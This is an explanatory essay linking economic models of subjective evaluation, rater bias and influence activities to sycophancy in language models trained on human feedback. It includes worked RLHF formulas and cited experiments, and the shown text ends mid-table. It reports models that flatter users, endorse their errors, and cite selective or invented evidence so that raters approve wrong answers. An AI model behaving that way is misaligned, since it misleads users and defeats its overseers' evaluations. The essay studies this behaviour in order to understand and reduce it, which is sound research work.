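# Subjective evaluation and influence activities as models of sycophancy in feedback-trained language models

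## How human judgement evaluates workers and trains language models

Subjective evaluation is the appraisal of work by a person's judgement, which no outside party can verify. Firms use it widely to set pay and promotion. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, use something close to it when they train a model on people's opinions of its answers. Workers evaluated this way sometimes put effort into pleasing the evaluator instead of doing the job, and language models trained on human ratings tend to flatter their users and agree with their mistakes. Economists have several models of the workers' behaviour, but it is an open question how far these also explain the behaviour of language models.

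A manager at an investment bank who is setting a junior banker's bonus has a record of the fees the banker brought in. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) point out in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that banks also care about the quality of the deals, the clients' satisfaction and the time the banker spent training younger colleagues, but these are not on record. The manager forms an opinion from meetings, reports and office talk, and bases the bonus on it.

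For example, a user might tell a language model that their household budget saves 12 per cent of income, when the true figure is 9 per cent, and ask how to save more. The model produces two answers, one that bases its tips on the 12 per cent figure and another that first corrects it. A rater, who scores or compares model outputs, has a few minutes to read both and marks the better one.

The manager and the rater both judge something they see only in part, and their verdict affects what they judge. A third party could recheck the user's sum, but not the verdict that one answer is more helpful overall than the other. The banker can earn a larger bonus by making better deals or by making a better impression on the manager, just as an answer can win the comparison because it is right or because it reads well.

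### Why firms rely on judgement

Paying workers by the piece works when a firm can count their output. *What Happens within Firms?* (Prendergast, 1998), a survey of research on pay, describes a study of a windscreen-fitting company whose productivity rose by about 35 per cent when it introduced piece rates, with almost half of the gain coming from able workers joining and less able ones leaving. But fitted windscreens are unusually easy to count. Prendergast writes that a comprehensive objective measure of a worker's performance is almost impossible to obtain in most firms.

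When firms tie pay to a poor measure, workers tend to improve the measure even when doing so doesn't help the firm. Baker and colleagues describe how division managers at Heinz, the food company, received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. Sears paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profits on repairs, and the mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs.

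The same authors put the problem into a small model. A worker's effort raises the worker's true contribution, which no court could verify, and also raises a measure that a court could. On some days effort moves the measure more than the contribution, on other days less. Write μ for the ratio between the two effects, with an average of 1; the worker knows the day's μ and the firm does not. If the contribution is worth 1 to the firm, and the firm can pay only on the measure, the best bonus is

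$$\text{bonus} = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}$$

If the measure is faithful, the variance is zero and the firm pays the full value of the contribution. If the variance is 3, the firm pays a quarter of that value, because a larger bonus would mostly buy effort on the wrong days. So a bad measure leaves the firm with weak incentives, and the opinion of a supervisor who sees the work up close can partly correct this. Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker famous for its piece rates, still paid half of a typical worker's earnings as a bonus that depended on management's view of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability.

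Santos-Pinto (2022), in *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers*, observes that the quality of software, films or research papers may become clear only in the distant future, while the employer has to pay the worker now. Lang (2023), in *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*, adds that agents find subjective measures harder to manipulate than objective ones. Much of the dispute is about whether that still holds when the agent is a language model and the judge is a person with only a few minutes to decide.

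"Agent" here is the economists' term for the party who does the work, and the principal is the party who wants it done. In the simplest models, including Lang's, the principal also judges the work. In a large firm, the judge is a supervisor who neither owns the result nor sees all of it.

### Training on human feedback

Developers of language models also have trouble measuring performance. No one can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can look at two answers and choose the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) emerged as a way to solve problems that are hard to specify, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. When a program can check the result, as with a mathematics problem whose answer is on file, developers also train directly on the check. Lincoln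 Electric similarly uses a piece rate for work that can be counted and judgement for the rest.

The developer takes a model that has learned to continue text and trains it further on examples of questions with good answers, until it responds as an assistant would. The model can give many responses to the same prompt, some more likely than others, so researchers treat it as a probability distribution over responses and call it a policy. The model before any training on feedback is the base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$.

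Next come the comparisons. Raters see a prompt $x$ with two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and choose one. The developer then fits a reward model, usually a copy of the language model itself with an altered last layer, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

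If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the probability to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 to about 88 per cent. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, this means minimising the negative logarithm of the formula, averaged over all comparisons, which penalises a confident wrong prediction far more than a hesitant one. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. The formula has no term for truth or quality, so the reward summarises what raters chose, whatever their reasons.

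In the last step the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Left unchecked, this would push the policy into strange territory, since the reward is, as Lambert puts it, at best a proxy for the real objective. Developers therefore add a penalty for leaving the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal for each prompt as

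$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero when they coincide. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The new probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the policy towards high reward. When β is near zero, the policy hardly changes, and when β is large, the highest-reward responses take most of the probability. A response that has zero probability under the base policy stays at zero for any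 β.

In the Bradley-Terry model, $e^{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}$ is the odds that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$. Optimisation multiplies the relative frequency of the two responses by those odds raised to the power β. Suppose that the base policy builds on the wrong budget figure 20 per cent of the time and corrects it 80 per cent of the time, and that hurried raters prefer the uncorrected answer in 60 per cent of comparisons (odds of 1.5 to 1). The share of uncorrected answers rises to 27 per cent at β = 1, 65 per cent at β = 5 and 94 per cent at β = 10. If the raters had preferred the corrected answer by the same slight margin, β = 10 would have reduced that share to less than 1 per cent.

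Real training only approximates this. Shapira and colleagues note that the usual algorithms come close when they run nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model, and reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons.

Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without changing the policy. The developer draws N responses from the base policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. Increasing N has a similar effect to increasing β, because the highest reward in a larger sample tends to be higher.

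### Where the comparison with a firm fits, and where it strains

The developer is the principal, the raters and the reward model together are the supervisor, and the policy is the agent. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that match these roles fairly well: whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator approves it, and what score it earns in training. In the paper's programming task, correctness, which is what the principal wants, was measured with an average of 34 tests per problem. Evaluators in a pilot study, who were doing the supervisor's job, wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program when left to judge programs in their own way.

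Machine learning textbooks already call the model an "agent". *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats the language model as the agent and the reward model as the environment that reacts to it. An agent in this sense is only whatever produces the actions and receives the rewards. It need not want anything, unlike the economists' agent, which has interests and compares costs.

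The comparison first weakens on the supervisor's side, because the user is sometimes both customer and rater. On ChatbotArena, a public platform that supplied some of Wen and colleagues' training data, people enter their own prompts and choose between answers from two models. Firms also let consumers evaluate workers, as Santos-Pinto mentions, but a diner who rates a waiter has eaten the meal, while people who rate an answer to their own question often asked it because they did not know the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that this arrangement produces more sycophancy than independent rating does, since a rater who shares a misconception in the prompt will tend to favour the answer that repeats it.

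Unlike a manager, a reward model stays fixed during a round of training while the policy changes. A manager who keeps receiving glowing reports of thin work may eventually notice, but a reward model that overrates confident prose will do so for the whole round. Developers can refit it between rounds, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes doing so with the updated language model and new human feedback. The difference is therefore one of degree, though refitting helps only if the raters notice what the first reward model missed.

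A larger difference is that a firm that promises a bonus for good work can save money by calling the work poor. Baker and colleagues rely on the firm's concern for its reputation to hold it to its promise, and Lang relies on pay with a random element. A policy is not paid, so the developer saves nothing by scoring it low. The research on employers' honesty therefore has no obvious counterpart in training, but the research on how workers respond to a judge who can err may apply.

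### Sycophancy and the six views

Sycophancy means endorsing or flattering a user's stated or implied view when doing so conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. The answer that builds on the wrong savings rate is an example if the model would have got the sum right without the user's figure. Shapira and colleagues exclude errors that occur without a cue from the user, because those are failures of competence.

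Rater-directed behaviour is broader than sycophancy and covers any feature of an output that raises its rating without raising its quality. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice. After the model was trained on a reward model fitted to ChatbotArena preferences, human evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, while its accuracy barely improved. The evaluators' comments revealed several habits, including citing selective or invented evidence for wrong answers. This was not sycophancy, because no user had expressed an opinion for the model to echo. Conversely, sycophancy is rater-directed only when it raises the rating, and a rater who rechecks the budget will mark the flattering answer down.

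Why does training on human ratings produce such behaviour, and would the remedies that organisations use against it also work in training? Six views offer an explanation, and some of them are compatible.

The influence view treats flattery as a form of influence activity, which is effort spent on changing an evaluator's decision instead of producing value, and which imposes costs on the whole organisation. On the biased-rater view, the problem starts with judges who favour agreeable answers, much as managers give ratings that are too kind or too alike, and training amplifies this preference. On the conformity view, an agent whose reward depends on matching the evaluator's opinion will report that opinion and withhold its own information. On the persuasion view, the agent gains approval by choosing which evidence the rater sees. On the three-tier view, paid raters are also employees, and their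 own incentives need not favour careful judgement. On the selection view, training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, so a policy can come to resemble an ingratiating employee without acting strategically or being an agent in the economists' sense.

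## The influence view: agents spend effort swaying their evaluator

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts arrived at the theory of influence activity by asking why one firm doesn't end up owning everything. If a large firm buys a smaller one, lets it run itself and steps in only where that helps, the merged firm should do at least as well as the two did apart. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity*, a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, answer that a head office with the power to step in where it helps can also step in where it doesn't, which gives employees who would gain from a bad decision a reason to push for it.

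Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, traces the motive to the employment contract. Changing jobs is costly, and contracts usually don't compensate workers for what managers decide after hiring them, so those decisions leave employees better or worse off. If managers have discretion, employees waste time trying to influence those decisions. Milgrom's remedy is to limit discretion, above all over decisions that matter a lot to employees and very little to the firm, such as which of two equally able engineers gets a posting to Paris.

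Milgrom and Roberts treat bribery and favouritism as a cost of authority separate from influence costs. A firm can reduce that cost by appointing honest and wise managers, but influence costs remain because managers have to rely on others for information, often the people their decisions affect. A rater is in a similar position, since most of what the rater knows about an answer comes from the answer itself.

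### Three kinds of influence cost

The most visible loss is the time and ingenuity that people spend on influence. Milgrom and Roberts describe candidates for promotion who neglect their current work to polish their credentials, managers who avoid risky but profitable investments because a failure would look bad, and employees who spend their days working out what is on the agenda and how it might affect them.

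Influence activities also make decisions worse, because even a decision maker who understands everyone's motives can only sometimes infer the truth. The US Congress relies on the armed forces for information about what they need, and knows that they have reasons to distort it. But Congress can't tell how much of any one spending request comes from rivalry between the services, personal ambition or real concern for security, so it bases its decisions on information it knows to be unreliable.

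Finally, preventing influence activities has drawbacks, whichever method an organisation uses. Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, consider three methods. An organisation can limit access to decision makers, change its criteria to favour people who do productive work well, or pay directly for the effort it wants. They conclude that an efficient organisation uses pay only as a last resort. In their 1990 account, Japanese firms promote largely by seniority, which makes lobbying for promotion fairly pointless. Such rules generally put less qualified people in some key posts, and restricting communication means that managers decide without information that someone in the organisation had.

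Milgrom and Roberts's main case is the conglomerate Tenneco, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year it had lost 34 per cent of Houston's managers and 25 per cent of its exploration staff. Houston had paid large bonuses to key people, and a Tenneco executive insisted on one standard of pay for everyone. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that employees elsewhere in the group envied Houston's pay and lobbied over it, but they infer this lobbying without documenting it. They also allow that head office may simply have misjudged how much it could cut.

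*Influence Activities and Strategic Coordination*, a self-described exploratory study of one Fortune 100 company's internal and external markets, offers somewhat better evidence. Managers of profit centres haggled over price adjustments, and renegotiation cost more inside the company than in comparable dealings with outsiders. But internal suppliers disclosed more about their costs than external ones did, so the evidence does not count only against internal dealing. A field experiment among Chinese civil servants tests the theory more directly by changing what workers know about who will evaluate them.

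### Why a promise to ignore influence fails

Milgrom and Roberts assume that organisations have managers ignore attempts at influence and punish the worst of them wherever possible, but they argue that this policy often isn't credible.

A firm that wants its workers to concentrate on their current jobs may promise to promote the most productive one. When the time comes, the past year's work is already done, and the firm now wants whoever will be best in the new job. Training and credentials help predict that, so the firm will want to break its promise. The workers can see this coming, so they work on their credentials from the start. A contract could bind the firm in principle, but nobody can write one that covers every decision a manager may face.

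The rule is therefore hardest to keep once it has worked. *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (Powell, 2013) notes the same difficulty with closed-door policies, under which a decision maker refuses to hear certain information. Once the policy has deterred everyone from lobbying, both sides would gain if the decision maker listened at the last minute. Firms get round this by making it awkward for decision makers to change their minds. Executives overload their schedules, work far away from the people who want their attention, or hand the decision to somebody who follows the rules strictly and won't listen to anyone.

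### A signal-jamming model

Signal jamming means inflating a signal that the evaluator uses to infer quality. A small model shows how much of it to expect. The evaluator sees

$$s = q + a + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the worker's quality, $a$ is the worker's influence activity and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Quality and noise both vary around an average of zero, following a bell curve. Neither side knows $q$ in advance. The evaluator pays $b$ times the estimated quality, and influence costs the worker $a^2/2$, so each further unit is more expensive than the one before.

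The evaluator expects some amount of influence, $\hat a$, and subtracts it from the signal. Part of what remains is luck, so the evaluator gives it only partial weight:

$$\hat q = k\,(s-\hat a), \qquad k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

An extra unit of influence raises the worker's pay by $bk$. Its cost at the margin is $a$. The worker keeps going until the two are equal, so

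$$a = bk$$

If $b$ and both variances equal 1, then $k$ is 0.5, the worker chooses 0.5 units of influence, and the waste is 0.125.

The evaluator can do this calculation too, and subtracts exactly 0.5. The estimate is then right on average, and the worker's average pay is what it would have been without any influence. But if one worker stops trying to influence the evaluator, the evaluator can't see this and still subtracts 0.5, so the estimate of that worker falls by 0.25 on average. The worker saves 0.125 in effort but loses 0.25 in pay, and ends up 0.125 worse off. Powell borrows the term "interpretive adjustment" for the evaluator's correction and points out that it doesn't remove the worker's incentive to influence the evaluator.

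Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda observe that in many models of this type, the sender distorts the signal but the receiver's behaviour is not systematically distorted. In one such model, incumbent politicians work to look competent, but their chances of re-election stay the same. If raters fully discounted a language model's efforts to sway them, those efforts would be a nuisance but would not lead raters to approve more wrong answers. Yet in experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved a language model's answers more often after training, although its accuracy barely improved, which is hard to reconcile with full discounting.

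Suppose the evaluator also sees a measure of quality that the worker cannot influence, with a noise variance of 0.25. The best estimate weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The evaluator's prior knowledge has a precision of 1, the old signal 1 and the new one 4, so the weight on the old signal falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Influence also falls to 1/6, and the waste falls to about 0.014, a ninth of what it was. The variance of the evaluator's error drops from 0.5 to about 0.17. A comparable step in training would be to run tests on a program before asking a rater's opinion of it. Powell's example is a firm that hires outside consultants to gather information. He adds that outsiders are costly and lack inside knowledge.

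**The price of discretion.** The same model can put numbers on the credibility problem. Let the evaluator announce a weight $w$ in advance, and count the total cost as the variance of the error plus the cost of influence:

$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 + \frac{(bw)^2}{2}$$

With $b = 1$, the usual weight of 0.5 gives a total of 0.625, and ignoring the signal gives 1. The best weight is 0.4, which gives 0.6. But once the worker has acted on the announced 0.4, the evaluator makes smaller errors by using 0.5. The worker foresees this, so the total returns to 0.625.

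The loss is small here because the stakes are low. With $b = 3$, an evaluator who uses judgement freely faces a total of 1.625, while one who never sees the signal faces a total of 1. The worker now spends so much effort on influence that the information isn't worth having. The evaluator does better not to see the signal, provided they can stick to that policy.

### Disagreement, control and the boundaries of the firm

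Powell's own model has two managers who depend on each other and need two decisions. Both see the same signal about the state of the world, and each can push it in the direction that favours their preferred decision. The manager who controls a decision makes it alone. Each manager then exerts influence equal to

$$N\,\alpha\,\Delta\,\varphi$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions that the manager doesn't control, $\alpha$ is how much the manager cares about them, and $\Delta$ is how far apart the two managers' ideal decisions are. The last factor, $\varphi$, is the weight on the signal and has the same formula as $k$ above. A worker who is paid for looking good always wants a higher signal, so the simpler model doesn't need a separate term for disagreement.

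The amount of effort wasted on influence depends on how control of the decisions is divided. Suppose that $\alpha\Delta\varphi$ is 0.5 for both managers. If each controls one decision, each exerts 0.5 units of influence, and together they waste 0.25. If one manager controls both, that manager has no reason to lobby, but the other exerts 1 unit and wastes 0.5. Total influence is the same in both cases, but the waste doubles because a manager who lobbies more has to neglect increasingly important tasks.

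Powell assumes that influence shifts the signal without making it noisier. The decision maker can therefore subtract the shift exactly, and decisions are no worse than they would be without influence. This removes Milgrom and Roberts's second kind of influence cost, the one that Congress faces with the military. Powell also sets aside the possible benefit that people may gather useful information because they need to be credible to persuade. A language model that persuaded raters by adding relevant evidence would be helping them.

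*Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* (Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts, 1992) applies influence costs to firms in decline. The prospect of layoffs creates extra influence costs in a firm with several units, which helps explain why firms sell units that perform poorly. As Powell describes this model, selling a division means adopting a decision rule that can't depend on the division's information, so in the terms used above, the weight on the division's signal falls to zero. In Powell's own model, a sale divides control between the two managers, and some influence continues across the boundary. Both accounts make influence depend on circumstances, so they can be used to predict when it should peak.

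### From the manager to the reward model

Machine learning researchers have mostly applied principal-agent theory to problems other than influence. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Saig and colleagues on contracts with companies that train a classifier out of the customer's sight, or that might secretly answer a query with a cheaper language model. In both cases, the concern is that the company does too little work.

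*REALab* (2020), a platform for studying agents that tamper with their feedback, is closer to the subject. It cites evidence that recommendation algorithms can change how much people say they enjoyed films and jokes, so an algorithm can influence the evaluator's opinion as well as the feedback signal. The closest paper is probably *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which, as its title indicates, applies the theory of rent-seeking to language models and their reward models. That theory studies the resources people waste on capturing gains that a government hands out. Milgrom and Roberts regard their own theory as extending it to any central authority, public or private.

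Milgrom, Roberts and Powell wrote about people, and carrying their formulas over to RLHF is an analogy. Part of it is surprisingly exact. Let $a$ now stand for the amount of agreement with the user in a response, and suppose that under the base policy it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the reward rises by $k$ for each unit of agreement, the optimal policy has the same bell curve with its mean moved to

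$$a = \beta k$$

Optimisation pressure corresponds to the strength of pay in the worker's formula, $bk$, and the penalty for leaving the base policy corresponds to the worker's cost of influence. The penalty for a shift of $a$ is $a^2/2\beta$, which rises with the square of the shift, as the worker's cost does.

A worker who spends an afternoon flattering the boss loses that time for other work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that insert phrases such as "I agree with your perspective". Such phrases take almost no effort to produce, so the wasted effort that comes first in Milgrom and Roberts's list of costs mostly disappears. The other two costs remain, because a user may still build plans on a wrong savings rate and the developer may still spend resources on prevention.

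### Evaluators who discount and evaluators who don't

A naive evaluator in the signal-jamming model expects no influence and subtracts nothing. The worker's incentive is unchanged, because $\hat a$ doesn't appear in the formula $a = bk$. The difference lies in who pays. With $b$ and both variances at 1, the results are:

| | Discounting evaluator | Naive evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
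| Average error in estimated quality | 0 | +0.25 |
| Cost of influence | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Worker's position compared with no influence | −0.125 | +0.125 |

Under a discounting evaluator, workers would welcome a ban on influence. Under a naive one they would oppose it.

A reward model is a naive evaluator during a round of training, because it stays fixed while the policy changes. The same survey describes how the reward model inherits the association between agreement and approval, so it gives higher scores to responses that mirror the user's views. As training proceeds, agreement becomes common whether or not the user is right. It therefore becomes a weaker sign of quality, but the reward model keeps rewarding it as much as before.

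Building in the discount by subtracting the expected influence from every reward would not change the policy, because only differences between rewards matter. The deduction helps only a developer who uses the average reward to measure progress, since it removes the part of the rise that comes from flattery. To change the policy's behaviour, the developer has to lower $k$, the reward for each extra unit of agreement.

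### What fresh comparisons change

Refitting the reward model between rounds lowers $k$ mainly when the raters have changed, because they have grown tired of agreeable answers or have learned to check them. If they still like agreement as much as before, refitting will reproduce the old $k$, and more comparisons of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

If training has gone so far that the policy agrees with the user in nearly every response, two fresh responses to the same prompt will usually both agree. The developer then can't learn from the rater's choice between them what agreement is worth. That requires pairs in which only one response agrees, and the developer can get them by, for instance, mixing in responses from the base policy.

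Even a successful refit may not undo the damage. Suppose that training at β = 5 has raised the share of uncorrected budget answers to 65 per cent, as in the earlier example, and that raters then become more careful and prefer such answers by odds of only 1.1 to 1. If the developer trains again at β = 5 and penalises departures from the original base policy, the share falls to 29 per cent. If the developer instead continues from the latest policy and penalises only departures from that policy, the share rises to 75 per cent, because raters still prefer uncorrected answers, though less strongly, and training now starts from 65 per cent. These figures follow from the formula for the optimal policy.

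The developer has an advantage over a manager because a fixed reward model provides the commitment that Milgrom and Roberts's firms lack. If the developer lowers the weight on agreement before a round, nobody can raise it after seeing the responses. But the right weight to lower is hard to find. The user is often right, in which case agreeing is accurate, and a reward model that returns a single number doesn't separate what agreement earned for being correct from what it earned for being pleasant.

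## The biased-rater view: training amplifies what raters already favour

The biased-rater view requires fewer assumptions about the agent than the influence view does. If evaluators already favour certain kinds of work, any procedure that produces more of what they score highly will produce more of that work, without anyone having to plan it.

Research on workplace appraisal describes two such leanings. Leniency bias means that ratings are higher than performance warrants, and centrality bias means that ratings vary less than performance does. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, cite research in which 60 to 70 per cent of employees were rated in the top two categories of five-point scales. At the drug company Merck in the 1980s, supervisors placed the vast majority of employees in the top five of thirteen categories, and most of those in three.

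### Why supervisors rate too kindly and too alike

Golman and Bhatia show that even a manager who wants to be accurate can end up with both biases. Competence in the workforce varies around an average $\bar x$ with variance $\theta^2$. The manager sees a signal $y$ of one employee's competence, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A rating that is one point too high costs the manager one unit of discomfort, but a rating one point too low costs λ units, where λ is greater than 1. The manager may sympathise with the employee, or may not want to discourage them. The best rating is then

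$$z = \bar x + \frac{\theta^2}{\theta^2+\sigma^2}\,(y-\bar x) + c\,\frac{\theta\sigma}{\sqrt{\theta^2+\sigma^2}}$$

The first two terms are the manager's best guess, which gives the signal only partial weight, as in the signal-jamming model. This produces the centrality bias. The last term is the leniency. $c$ grows with λ and makes the rating just high enough that the chance of underrating the employee is $1/(1+\lambda)$.

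In Golman and Bhatia's example, the average is 50, θ is 8, σ is 6 and λ is 6. For two employees with signals of 60 and 40, the manager's best guesses are 56.4 and 43.6. The manager adds 5.1 to each, giving ratings of 61.5 and 48.7, so the 20-point gap between the signals shrinks to about 13. The weakest employees gain most. On average, someone whose true competence is 40 receives 8.7 points too many, while anyone above about 64 receives too few. If the manager could observe competence perfectly, both the added points and the narrowing of the gap would disappear.

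Grund and Przemeck (2012), in *Subjective performance appraisal and inequality aversion*, explain the same two biases differently. An earlier version, *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Inequality Aversion* (2008), describes a supervisor who cares about the welfare of subordinates who dislike inequality. This gives the supervisor a reason to raise everyone's ratings and to keep them close together. This supervisor distorts the ratings knowingly, whereas Golman and Bhatia's manager is hedging against a mistake.

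### What happens when a bonus depends on the rating

Kusterer and Sliwka (2025) tested these ideas in an online experiment, reported in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations* (*Management Science*). According to their 2023 manuscript, 780 workers typed out text from ten pages of hard-to-read images under time pressure. A separate group of people then acted as supervisors, each rating one worker from 0 to 100. The rating was supposed to match the percentage of images the worker had typed correctly, but most supervisors saw the result of only one page. They also saw how the whole group of workers had performed.

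The experiment had six versions with 130 pairs in each. In some versions, the worker received a bonus of up to $2 that rose with the rating and cost the supervisor nothing. In some, the supervisor earned less the further the rating was from the worker's true performance. In two versions, the supervisor could see four pages. True performance averaged between 42 and 43 in every version.

| Worker's bonus | Supervisor's pay | Pages seen | Average rating | Share of variation in performance that ratings predict |
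|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flat | 1 | 43.2 | 0.180 |
| Depends on rating | Flat | 1 | 51.5 | 0.075 |
| None | For accuracy | 1 | 42.6 | 0.120 |
| Depends on rating | For accuracy | 1 | 46.7 | 0.134 |
| Depends on rating | Flat | 4 | 50.4 | 0.168 |
| Depends on rating | For accuracy | 4 | 45.6 | 0.264 |

Supervisors were hardly lenient when no bonus was at stake. The bonus raised ratings by 8.3 points, and paying supervisors for accuracy removed about two thirds of that increase. The bonus also made ratings less informative when supervisors had flat pay. The evidence for this second effect is weaker, because the last column is descriptive and the loss in a related test, which used the ratings for imaginary promotions, was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

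The workers had finished typing before the experimenters assigned them to a version, and they never met their supervisors, so nothing they did could have produced the extra 8.3 points. This makes the result a fairly clean case of bias without influence activity.

The results support only half of Golman and Bhatia's account. Supervisors who saw four pages let their ratings follow the evidence more closely, as the theory of centrality predicts. The account also predicts that more evidence makes supervisors less lenient, but the average rating fell by only about one point, which could easily be chance. In this experiment, leniency came mostly from concern for the worker's pay. However, supervisors who were more generous in a separate money-sharing task were not especially lenient when a bonus was at stake, though they took longer over their ratings and made smaller errors.

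An employer can subtract any rating inflation that is the same for everyone. In Kusterer and Sliwka's model, supervisors' kindness therefore makes ratings less informative only when some supervisors are kinder than others and the employer can't tell which.

In real firms, supervisors can differ widely in how generously they rate. *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* (Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, 2017) uses records from 2004 to 2014 from a Scandinavian service company with about 13,000 employees. Moving to a supervisor whose ratings were one standard deviation more generous raised a worker's rating by 30 per cent. A single year under a supervisor at the 90th percentile of generosity, rather than the 10th, was worth 6 to 12 per cent of a year's salary over the worker's career at the firm.

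The teams of supervisors who gave high ratings also did better on objective measures, and the supervisors themselves earned more. Frederiksen and colleagues conclude that the differences in ratings come mainly from managerial ability rather than leniency. This explanation doesn't apply to someone who rates a language model's finished answer, because the rater had no part in producing it, so two raters who score the same answer differently must differ in judgement or taste.

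### What each bias does to training

If a rater is equally generous to every answer, that generosity cancels out in a comparison, because only the difference between the two answers counts. Differences in generosity between raters cancel out too, because the same person judges both answers. A developer who collects comparisons therefore avoids much of the problem faced by the firm that Frederiksen and colleagues study.

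Leniency does not cancel out when users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer. Suppose a good answer earns a thumbs-up 73 per cent of the time and a poor one 50 per cent. The log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) are then 1 and 0. Leniency that adds 2 to both raises the approval rates to 95 and 88 per cent. If the developer uses the approval rate as the reward, the gap between good and poor answers shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7. If the developer instead trains on the approved answers, starting from equal numbers of good and poor ones, the share of poor answers in the training examples rises from 41 to 48 per cent.

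Converting approval rates back into log-odds would restore the original gap if all users were equally generous in their ratings. If they aren't, the reward model may overrate a style of answer because the users who tend to receive it are more generous.

Centrality shrinks the differences between rewards. If it multiplies every difference by 0.64, as in Golman and Bhatia's example, training at β = 10 is equivalent to training at β = 6.4, since the optimal policy depends only on β times the reward. The developer can compensate by raising β, but that also magnifies any errors the reward model learned from a limited number of comparisons.

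Centrality appears in comparison data as choices closer to an even split. If half the raters click at random, an 80 per cent preference becomes 65 per cent, and the reward difference falls from 1.39 to 0.62. A 60 per cent preference becomes 55 per cent, and the difference falls from 0.41 to 0.20. The larger difference shrinks proportionally more, so a smaller β only approximates the effect.

Centrality does more harm when it affects some qualities more than others. A sensible rater gives less weight to whatever is hard to observe, and checking a household budget takes more work than noticing that an answer agrees with the user. Suppose correct arithmetic is worth 1 unit of reward and agreement is worth 0.6. An answer that corrects the user's savings rate then leads one that accepts the mistake by 0.4. If raters who can't easily check the sum give accuracy half its weight, the answer that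 accepts the mistake leads by 0.1. Starting from a base policy that accepts the mistake 20 per cent of the time, training at β = 5 lowers that rate to 3 per cent in the first case and raises it to 29 per cent in the second.

In Kusterer and Sliwka's study, supervisors were kind to the person they were rating. People who rate chatbot answers have little reason to be kind to the model, but they may well be kind to the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer the more supportive or face-saving answer even if they don't share the user's belief. This kindness favours one answer over the other, so comparing the two doesn't cancel it out.

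### Evidence of a taste for agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a preference in 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They had the language model GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the other features held equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

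Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest one. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can amplify even a preference that small. If raters chose the uncorrected budget answer only 56 per cent of the time, training would raise its share from 20 per cent to about 45 per cent at β = 5 and 74 per cent at β = 10.

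Sharma and colleagues' regression held truthfulness constant, but it didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did, using a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model matched the majority label of three of the paper's authors on 92 per cent of a test set.

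They applied this to hh-rlhf, ChatbotArena and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries compare answers. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | ChatbotArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
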